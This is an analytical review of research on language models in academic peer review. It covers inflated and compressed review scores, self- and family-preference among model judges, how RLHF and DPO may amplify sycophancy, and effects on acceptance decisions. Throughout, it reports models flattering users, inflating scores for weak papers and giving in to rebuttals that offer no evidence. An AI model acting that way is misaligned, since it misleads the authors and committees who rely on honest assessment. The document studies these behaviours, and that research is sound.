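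Both conditions hold at ICLR, where assisted reviews were more lenient mainly toward weak papers and LLM-assisted papers were weaker on average. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper to remove the effect of quality. Scores in assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than in human reviews for 405 LLM-assisted papers, and 0.244 points higher for 10,540 human-written papers.

The apparent preference for LLM-assisted papers therefore fell from 0.38 points to 0.096 (p = 0.058). The p-value is from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a preference for those papers. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12.

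They then repeated the comparison at different levels of quality, using a set-aside human review to sort the papers:

| Set-aside score | LLM-assisted papers | Extra favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.04 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.37 | 0.14 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Weighted by the number of LLM-assisted papers, they average about 0.05 points.

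Sharma and colleagues attribute the original 0.38 to leniency toward weak papers, but based on their own figures, this seems to explain only part of it. About 52% of the LLM-assisted papers had a set-aside score of 3 or lower, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. If assisted reviews add 0.45 points to such papers and nothing to the rest, the difference in shares produces an interaction of only 0.11. When the researchers ran the regression separately at each quality level, the interaction was still about 0.5 for papers with a set-aside score of 5 or 6.

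It shrank only when they compared reviews of the same paper, so most of the 0.38 probably reflects other differences between the papers that got assisted reviews and those that didn't. These may still be differences in quality, because a single human score is too noisy to measure quality well.

### What the real reviews could miss

These data do not rule out a small preference for LLM text. Only 685 of the 74,414 ICLR pairs combine an LLM-assisted paper with an LLM-assisted review. The within-paper estimate of 0.096 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points, judging by how much reviews of the same paper usually differ. The estimate is therefore compatible both with no preference and with an effect about as large as the one in *LLM-REVal*.

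The results for accepted papers hint at a real effect, although none is significant alone. In comparisons between reviews of the same paper, the extra favour toward LLM-assisted papers was 0.12 points for accepted ICLR papers, 0.27 at NeurIPS 2024 and 0.15 at NeurIPS 2025, where the scale has only six points. Nearly all the available NeurIPS papers had also been accepted, so leniency toward weak papers should matter little. Combining the three one-tailed p-values by a standard method gives about 0.03. But the three comparisons include only 189 LLM-assisted papers in total, and they were not planned as a joint test.

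Detector errors would make a real preference look smaller. The detector compares a paper's word frequencies with those of text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it can miss papers written with Claude or Gemini. It classed only 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers as LLM-assisted. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 ICLR 2027 submissions and found none declaring that no AI was used. Use has probably grown since 2025, but many papers in the "human-written" group must have had some help from a language model. The comparison is therefore between papers with many words typical of GPT models and papers with fewer.

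Using final scores could also hide an effect, because reviewers tend to move toward one another's scores during the discussion, which narrows any initial difference between assisted and human reviews.

Human reviewers are an uncertain baseline as well. Among papers with a set-aside score of 3 or lower, they rated LLM-assisted papers about a point below human-written ones. The LLM-assisted papers may have been worse in ways that the set-aside score missed, or the reviewers may have disliked recognisable LLM prose. If they disliked the prose, a reviewer who didn't penalise it would seem to favour LLM-assisted papers by comparison.

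### Wholly generated and partly assisted papers

In reviews generated for Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 60 LLM-assisted ICLR 2025 papers 2.25 points above the human average and 480 human-written papers 1.62 points above it. The 0.63-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and seems at first to show a strong preference for LLM-assisted papers.

Score compression could produce this difference on its own. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 will exceed the human average by more when that average is low. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 scored LLM-assisted papers about 0.9 points lower than human-written ones. If the same was true in this sample, GPT-4o also scored the LLM-assisted papers lower, by about 0.3 points. In a sample of accepted papers, the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was practically the same for LLM-assisted and human-written papers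 (a difference of −0.04 points).

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, gave generated papers higher scores outright. The most obvious explanation is that the papers were different. In *LLM-REVal*, models supplied the ideas, the results and all the prose. At ICLR, people had presumably done most of the research, and a paper counted as LLM-assisted if models had written more than an estimated 15% of its text. If the effect grows with the amount of LLM text, as the polishing test suggests, it would be small in such papers. If invented results caused the advantage, most ICLR papers wouldn't have it.

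Human control over the scores may also explain the small effect in the assisted reviews, since a person could lower the score that a model suggested. It can't explain the GPT-4o result, where no person intervened.

The two research groups also measured different things. The polishing test compares a model's scores for two versions of a paper, while the ICLR analysis compares model-assisted or model-generated reviews with human ones. If polishing raises human and model scores equally, the polishing test will show a gain, but the ICLR analysis will show no preference specific to models. Having human reviewers score the original and polished papers from *LLM-REVal* would show whether this happened.

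### Tests with several authoring and reviewing models

In the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote the papers, and the two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Baumann and colleagues call this consistent with self-preference.

This result could equally mean that GPT reviewers respond more to rewriting by any model. Testing that would have required Claude to rewrite the papers too. If each model family favoured its own text, Claude's rewrites should have gained more from the Claude reviewer than from the GPT reviewers. The Claude reviewer's smaller increases weren't due to scores already being near the top of the scale, because the GPT reviewers had scored the original papers higher.

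GPT-5.1 raised its scores more for GPT-5.4's rewrites than for its own, which counts against a preference for its own text specifically. It may still have favoured text from its model family.

In their later experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues used both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite papers. Comparing how Claude Sonnet 5 and the other reviewers scored each rewriter's papers would test more directly whether reviewers favor papers rewritten by a model from their own family.

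A full grid does exist for abstracts. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models each wrote a version of 100 paper abstracts, and each of the same five then chose between every model's version and the human one. They did the same with product descriptions and film summaries. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results with this model:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

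Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which model $j$ picked model $i$'s text over the human text, and $\mu$ is a baseline. The term $a_i$ is how attractive model $i$'s text is to all the models, and $b_j$ is how readily model $j$ picks LLM text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures self-preference, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. When every model judges text from every model, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the average share for models judging their own text minus the average share for models judging one another's.

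For the paper abstracts, these averages were 60.5% and 61.5%, so models picked their own text slightly less often than other models picked it. The estimate of $\gamma$ is −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.6 to 2.7. Żatuchin also recalculated $\gamma$ for all 120 ways of assigning a "self" reviewer to each author, and 74% gave a value at least as high as the real one. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 points.

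The same models picked LLM abstracts about 61% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The preference was stronger for product descriptions, where each model picked GPT-4's version over the human one in 77% to 95% of choices, while people picked it 36% of the time. In this experiment, the models seem to have preferred LLM text in general without specially favouring their own.

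The result is limited to short texts and models from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between two abstracts is much simpler than writing a review. Many choices also depended on which text came first. Showing every pair in both orders keeps this from favouring either text, but it pulls the shares toward 50% and makes preferences look weaker. Żatuchin discloses a financial interest. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and whether models share one taste affects its business.

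Self-preference does appear in some other tasks. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to a question-answering experiment and found a self-preference of 15 percentage points. In that experiment, a model's own text matched the model's existing judgment of the answer, so agreement with the content could explain the result. Similarly, a DeepSeek reviewer in *LLM-REVal* may find the results in generated papers plausible when a DeepSeek model predicted them. However, the small comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini gave no sign of this.

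Family preference is less certain than self-preference in the strict sense. Laurito and colleagues tested only two models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which didn't favour each other's text. Other studies that Żatuchin cites, mostly on tasks unlike peer review, found that models favoured text from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checked for family preference in a related task, in which panels of three judge models decided whether an AI reviewer had found an error planted in a paper. If family made no difference, the judge from the reviewer's own family would be the odd one out in about a third of split votes. It was the odd one out in only 25% of split votes on astrophysics papers and 23% on machine learning papers. These combined shares don't show whether judges favored their own family, because a biased judge would stand alone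 more often when the others decided the reviewer had missed the error and less often when they decided it had found it.

A larger grid of full papers and review scores could give a clearer answer, and adding models would help more than adding papers. Żatuchin calculates that a grid of five models with 200 choices per cell would detect a self-preference of 5 points 66% of the time. Increasing the choices to 1,000 would raise this to 81%, while using eight models with 200 choices would raise it to 86%. The grid would also need several models from each company to distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for its family's.

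## Whether approval-based post-training causes these biases

A common explanation for these biases is that developers train language models to win people's approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that human raters prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. If raters like agreement and praise, the model may learn to give them, including when it reviews a paper.

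Experiments show that approval-based post-training can make models more sycophantic. Of the reviewing biases, it best explains why a model gives way to a rebuttal. It explains inflated scores less well, because the closest available test found that a model was equally lenient toward weak research before and after post-training.

### From raters' preferences to a model's answers

Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that raters prefer one answer to the other:

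$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. If an agreeable answer's reward is 0.5 higher than a critical answer's, raters prefer the agreeable answer 62% of the time.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. To stop it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The new policy $\pi$ maximises

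$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. A smaller $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on the exact solution to this problem, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

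$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, one can rearrange the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

$Z(x)$ cancels out in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is its reward bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.25, the odds are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

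| Agreeable answers before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% |

In the last row, training on the preferences of raters who prefer agreement only 62% of the time produces a model that agrees 88% of the time. By the same formula, if raters preferred the critical answer 62% of the time, training would make agreement rarer by the same factor.

A review score can take many values, so training shifts the distribution of scores. If the reference model's scores for a paper vary from run to run in a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and each extra point of score adds $k$ to the reward, training raises the average score by $ks^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. With $k=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and $s=1$, the average rises by 2 points.

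In this simple case, approval-based training raises scores but does not narrow the gaps between them, except near the top of the scale. It could explain why weak papers gain the most only if raters value an extra point more when the paper is bad, or if the model is less sure how to score bad papers.

### Evidence that training amplifies agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023; a different Sharma from the peer-review study) provided early evidence on what raters prefer. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than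 about 6 percentage points.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three collections of human choices. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer validated the user's claim.

| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 4.1 |
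| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 4.2 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the effect of training with a $\beta$ of 0.25, assuming that the reward model learned exactly these preferences and that agreeableness alone caused them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preferences weak, but training on even a weak preference could change behaviour considerably.

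Much of that change might be harmless. Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right, for example about a factual claim. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect on a model therefore depends on which data its developer uses.

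The evidence from reward models is also mixed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting responses a higher one on the rest.

They then had a model generate several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates made the answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on human preferences than before it.

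Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found more mixed results for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to select the highest-reward responses from an earlier model, those responses were less likely to repeat mistakes or accept wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

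The best-known case in a product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The account supports the hypothesis, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

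The approval can also come from another model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge that graded its answers against written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony criteria rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers picked 20 values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The rate was higher for all 20 values. But when the researchers picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

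### Whose approval is at stake

In nearly all of this work, the model might be trying to please a user who has stated an opinion. A conference that requests a review has no stake in whether the review is positive. The author does, but takes no part in the exchange until the rebuttal.

| Situation | Who writes the user's message | What the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A conference requests a review | Conference | No reason to flatter the author |
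| An author asks for feedback before submitting | Author | Higher scores than for the conference |
| An author replies directly to the model's review | Author | Scores rise |
| A conference forwards the author's reply as a document | Conference | Scores rise less |

In the first situation, a sycophantic model would be as critical as its user, the conference, asked it to be. Models did give lower scores when a prompt told them to be harsh, but so would any model that follows instructions. Even then, scores often stayed well above the human average. *Gen-Review* (2025) likewise found that generated reviews strongly favoured positive outcomes even though the model generally followed its instructions.

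Approval-based post-training could explain inflated conference reviews only if it has taught models to praise any work they assess. This could happen if people who ask chatbots for feedback are usually asking about their own writing and reward praise.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. The feedback was usually more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. A similar test for papers would give a model the same paper several times, with different notes saying that the user wrote it, is reviewing it, or competes with its authors. If the score barely changed, seeking the user's approval would be an unlikely explanation for inflated scores, though a habit of praising papers regardless of the user could still explain them.

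If post-training causes the habit of praise, its effect would also have to depend on the task and the model. GPT-4o praised papers as a reviewer but was harsher than human area chairs as a meta-reviewer. Models from different developers also differ widely in how much they praise. In reviews of 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, Fichtl and colleagues found at least one of six stock phrases of praise in 30 reviews by Llama, 22 by Qwen and 3 by GPT. All three are post-trained chat models, so post-training alone does not make a reviewer praise papers heavily.

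One possible reason for such differences is who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training rewards agreement more strongly when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because people may favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. Users who give thumbs-up ratings are rating answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, models trained heavily on these ratings should be more lenient toward a paper when the user wrote it.

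### Other explanations for inflated scores

Reviewers could also inflate scores because they fail to notice a paper's faults. Such a reviewer would overrate weak papers and score strong ones about right, which is close to the observed pattern.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise weak research plans. They extracted 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and labelled each proposal weak or strong based on human reviewers' soundness scores for the full paper. The twelve models tested approved, on average, 92% of the strong proposals and 74% of the weak ones. Researchers who saw only the plans relabelled 327 of the proposals, and the models still approved 65% of those the researchers judged unsound.

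The models can detect some faults. When Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Yet it approved about 35% of the naturally weak proposals. Apparently it either fails to detect subtler faults or gives them too little weight to reject the proposal.

A comparison of model sizes suggests that missed faults are only part of the problem. The smallest Qwen3.5 model that Ho and colleagues tested, with 2 billion parameters, approved 69% of weak proposals and 72% of strong ones, barely distinguishing them. The version with 35 billion parameters distinguished them better, approving 81% and 93%, but it also approved more of the weak proposals than the smaller model did. GPT-5 also gave full papers inflated scores even though it found about as many faults as a human reviewer.

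Models may also take a manuscript's claims as given. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) describes models that spotted possible flaws in an experimental setup but concluded that the experiment had worked because the manuscript said so. The paper attributes this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up new information from its prompt. To learn from a text, a model has to accept some of what it reads. If this explanation is right, models should inflate their reviews whoever the user is, and do so more when a manuscript makes stronger claims. The evidence is thin because the demonstration used a single test paper.

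A third possibility is that models don't know how conferences use their scales. If so, giving them reference papers or real scores should remove the inflation, but the reference papers that Zhu and colleagues supplied only reduced it. The proposals also suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Ho and colleagues asked only whether a plan was weak or strong, so the model had no ten-point scale to misread, though it could still misjudge how strict that division should be.

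Finally, models may imitate the reviews in their training data. Most published NeurIPS and ICML reviews are of accepted papers, so a model that imitated them would tend to write favourable reviews. But ICLR also publishes its reviews of rejected papers, and several models gave higher scores on average than human reviewers gave even to accepted papers.

### The same model before and after post-training

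Testing a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training, could help distinguish these explanations. If approval-based training causes the inflation, the base model should be less lenient than the post-trained one. If the cause is missed faults, trust in the paper's claims or imitation of published reviews, the base model should already be lenient.

Ho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on their proposals. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it often includes training on preferences. In the strict prompt, the researchers told the model to call a proposal weak unless there was clear evidence that it was strong.

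| Prompt | Version | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Base | 81.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard | Instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 92.8% |
| Strict | Base | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Strict | Instruction-tuned | 10.7% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the tuned and untuned versions gave almost identical results. If approval-based training were the main source of leniency, the tuned version should have approved many more weak proposals. With the strict prompt, it approved more weak proposals but also more strong ones, and it was slightly better at telling them apart.

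This is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis as an explanation of inflation, but it covers only one model family. The models judged short plans instead of full papers, and they chose between two labels instead of giving a score. Qwen's base model may also be a poor stand-in for a model without assistant training. It was able to follow a prompt that asked for a justification and a label in a fixed format, so its training data probably included many instructions and answers, perhaps including text by post-trained models.

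The comparison also covers all of instruction tuning at once, so if one stage made the model more lenient and another made it stricter, the effects could have cancelled out.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), the instruction-tuned versions of two models separated good papers from bad better than the base versions did. When predicting whether papers would be accepted or rejected, the tuned versions scored 0.663 against 0.559 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.625 against 0.546 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting the instructions barely improved the base models, because they tend to give every item the same rating.

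Score compression can therefore exist without approval-based training, and post-training may even reduce it. But the cause may differ between base and post-trained models. A base model may give papers identical scores because it doesn't understand the task, while a post-trained model may do so because it avoids harsh judgements.

There seems to be no published test in which the same model scored the same full papers before and after preference training. Such a test would need a model whose developer has released a version from each training stage. Each version would score the same papers, then score them again after a rebuttal that offers no evidence.

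Base models usually need worked examples before they can review papers. Every version of the model would have to get the same examples, because a few real reviews with real scores would also teach it how people use the scale. If scores became inflated only after the preference stage, approval-based training would be the likely cause. If they were inflated from the start and stayed that way to the same degree, the other explanations would become more likely.

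### Reviewers trained on human reviews

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) ran a related experiment in the opposite direction, training a post-trained model further on human reviews. In *OpenReviewer*, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 79,000 confident reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, then tested it on 400 unseen papers.

| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human mean |
|---|---|---|
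| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 2.77 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 |
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | |

Fine-tuning removed all 2.7 points of inflation. It also brought scores closer to the human mean, but a reviewer that gave every paper a 5.4 would have come about as close, if the human averages are normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 1.2.

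But OpenReviewer did more than repeat the average score. Its scores varied almost as much as the human scores, and the reported averages and spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the human mean. Based on the earlier estimate for ICLR 2026, the correlation for a new human reviewer would be about 0.3.

Training on the public record of these two conferences produced scores that matched human ones, which weakens the argument that models inflate scores by imitating that record as a whole. They could still inflate scores by imitating a favourable part of it, or praise from elsewhere on the internet.

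The experiment provides less evidence about approval-based training, because the human reviews could have corrected the model's inflated scores either by teaching it the scale or by overwriting a learned habit of praise. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama on the same reviews would not separate these explanations either, since the base and post-trained versions would probably both end up near the human average. A more informative test would be to teach the post-trained model only how often conferences give each score, without showing it any critical reviews.

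*ReviewRL* (2025) found a similar pattern across more models. General instruction-tuned models matched human ratings worst, and models fine-tuned on peer reviews matched them clearly better. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning improved the match further. So reinforcement learning does not in itself make a reviewer lenient, and its effect depends on what it rewards.

### Rebuttals and rewritten papers

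Approval-based training explains models' responses to rebuttals better than it explains their initial scores. When a rebuttal arrives as a reply to the model's own review, the author is in effect the user, and agreeing with the author means raising the score.

Reward models sometimes favour responses that give in when a user objects. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often after a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" than after a tentative suggestion. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the same challenge in 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

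Kim and Khashabi found that models accept an argument more often when it comes as a user's reply than when it appears in a side-by-side comparison. Poor judgment of arguments would not obviously explain this difference. Furtmann and Gerard's medical preprint is evidence against a general tendency to please, but they did not test whether models give way to objections.

Imitation of human reviewers, rather than approval-based post-training, could partly explain why models raise their scores after a rebuttal. A model trained on human reviewers' exchanges with authors would learn that scores tend to rise after a rebuttal. But most human reviewers don't change their scores, so imitation would explain the behavior only if models greatly exaggerated the human pattern.

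The model's uncertainty could also contribute. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training changes behaviour most on questions where the original model sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees. If the model almost always gives the same answer, a modest reward changes little. A model that is unsure of a criticism should therefore give way more easily when authors contest it. Researchers could test this by generating several reviews of each paper and checking whether authors are more successful when they contest criticisms that appear in only one review.

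None of these experiments shows that preference training caused the rise in review scores, because nobody compared how a model responds to rebuttals before and after that training. The hypothesis is better supported than the alternatives here mainly because it predicts that a model's response depends on who is speaking, as Kim and Khashabi found.

Approval-based training is a less natural explanation for the score gains from rewriting. It rewards the text a model writes, so it would affect how the model scores other people's prose only if the model also applied the raters' taste to papers. That is possible, since raters who like confident answers might teach a model that confidence is a sign of quality.

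A simpler explanation for the score gains is that the reviewer model accepts a paper's claims without checking them. Rewriting often made the claims bolder, and such a model would score bolder claims higher even without preference training.

### Familiar text and self-recognition

Training a model for human approval does not directly reward it for preferring its own writing. Research on self-preference has focused on two other explanations, familiarity and self-recognition.

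Familiarity means that a model favours text it finds easy to predict. The standard measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word $w_t$ after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

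Panickssery and colleagues argued in 2024 that models favour their own text because they can tell it from others', an explanation called self-recognition. They found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Wataoka and colleagues, also in 2024, attributed the preference to familiarity.

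*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both accounts with nine open-weight models as judges. It measured self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own output. Among texts with the lowest perplexity, where familiarity should be about equal, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all of the bias on health questions, but not on programming tasks.

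Self-recognition made a larger difference. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own outputs that it failed to identify. However, the preference might produce the apparent recognition, if a judge claims an answer as its own because it thinks the answer is good.

Changing the label on a text avoids this problem, because the text stays the same. In one set of results in the study of self- and other-labels, judges gave these average scores:

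| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 5.16 | 4.60 |
| Another model | 5.09 | 4.52 |

The label changed the score by almost 0.6 points, while the actual author changed it by less than 0.1. Familiarity can't explain the label's effect, since the words were identical. But conference papers are anonymous, so a reviewer would have to recognise its own writing without a label, and scores for unlabelled text differed very little between authors.

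Some apparent self-preference is just bad judging. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A weak judge, by contrast, may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared self-preference with a control group to allow for such errors. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control level.

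The evidence from papers mostly shows that models share a preference for LLM text. GPT-4o and Gemini also favoured the DeepSeek papers in *LLM-REVal*, and models comparing abstracts didn't favour their own. Self-recognition can't explain this shared preference, but familiarity can if language models find one another's prose easier to predict than human prose.

Post-training could therefore contribute indirectly. If developers train their models on similar preferences, the models may come to write alike, and each may then predict the others' text more easily. But the generated papers in *LLM-REVal* had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, which would normally make text harder to predict. To test whether predictability explains the higher scores, researchers could measure each paper's perplexity for the model that reviews it, then compare human-written and generated papers with the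 same perplexity. If the generated papers still scored higher, there would have to be another cause, such as the suspiciously tidy results that the authoring model had invented.

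## Effects on acceptance decisions and ways to reduce the biases

In most of the experiments described so far, a model gave a score and nobody acted on it. At a conference, a person submits the review, an area chair reads it alongside several others, and a committee decides whether to accept the paper. Each of them can correct a bias in the review or let it affect the decision.

### Assisted reviews and final decisions

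LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 gave scores about 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and reviews generated by GPT-4o alone gave scores about 1.6 points higher. In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, each extra point of mean score multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28, which allows a rough estimate of how such differences affect acceptance. If one of a paper's four reviews is 0.25 points too high, the mean rises by 0.06 points and a 50% chance of acceptance becomes 55%. If that review is 1.6 points too high, the chance becomes 79%.

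Both figures are probably too high. The regression compares different papers, so a higher mean score partly reflects a better paper. An area chair can also discount a review that looks too generous. Assisted reviews were lenient mainly toward weak papers, most of which the conference would have rejected anyway.

The boost matters mainly because it is uneven. Conference space is limited, so a borderline paper that happens to get a lenient review can take the place of one that doesn't.

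Sharma and colleagues also measured how often a review agreed with the final decision, counting any score above 5 as a vote to accept. Human reviews agreed 77.7% of the time and assisted reviews 73.8%. Rejecting every paper would have agreed with about 68% of decisions, so human reviews beat that baseline by about 10 percentage points and assisted reviews by only about 6. The gap between human and assisted reviews was largest for weak papers. When the set-aside human score was 3, human reviews agreed with 80.8% of decisions and assisted reviews with 73.5%. When that score was 8, the two rates were nearly equal.

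Among papers with a set-aside score of 5, 91.6% of the assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision favoured a paper that the conference rejected. This is hard to interpret without the same figure for human reviews, which Sharma and colleagues don't give. The conference probably rejected most of these papers, so any reviewer who disagreed with a decision would usually be favouring a rejected paper.

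The lower agreement also doesn't prove that using a model made the reviews worse. Reviewers decide for themselves whether to use one, and those who do may be busier or know less about the paper's subject, so they might have agreed with the committee less often even without a model. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy either, because an inflated review that helped a weak paper get in would count as agreeing with the decision.

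### LLM-assisted meta-reviews

Area chairs use language models too. By the same word-frequency test, up to 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews were LLM-assisted. Sharma and colleagues compared decisions on papers with similar scores, adjusting for the mean score, the disagreement between reviewers and the research area. The odds of acceptance were about 1.24 times as high for papers with an assisted meta-review (coefficient 0.214, $e^{0.214} \approx 1.24$), which is enough to raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 55%.

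The published confidence interval, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow. With about 19,000 papers, a logistic regression can't estimate such a coefficient more precisely than about ±0.06, and the real margin is probably closer to ±0.1. The association would still be positive even with the wider margin.

The model may not have influenced the decision. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use a model to write acceptances, which mostly require summarising the reviews, and write rejections themselves because those need careful argument. In that case, the decision determines whether they use a model. Lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use one. Finally, favourable meta-reviews may contain more of the words that the detector associates with language models, so it would label more of them as assisted.

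The meta-reviews that GPT-4o wrote on its own also count against the idea that area chairs were following its advice, since it accepted far fewer papers than they did. If area chairs had copied a model's verdicts, GPT-4o's decisions should have matched the assisted meta-reviews better than the human ones, but they matched 68.9% of the assisted decisions and 76.9% of the human ones. The lower figure doesn't show that the assisted area chairs resisted the model's advice, because they accepted more papers than the unassisted ones, and GPT-4o failed to accept about 60% of the papers that each group accepted. The assisted area chairs may also have used other models or prompts.

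### How well scores predict decisions

Baumann and colleagues measured how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance, reported earlier as 82% and 71%, that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{acc}} > s_{\text{rej}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{acc}} = s_{\text{rej}}).$$

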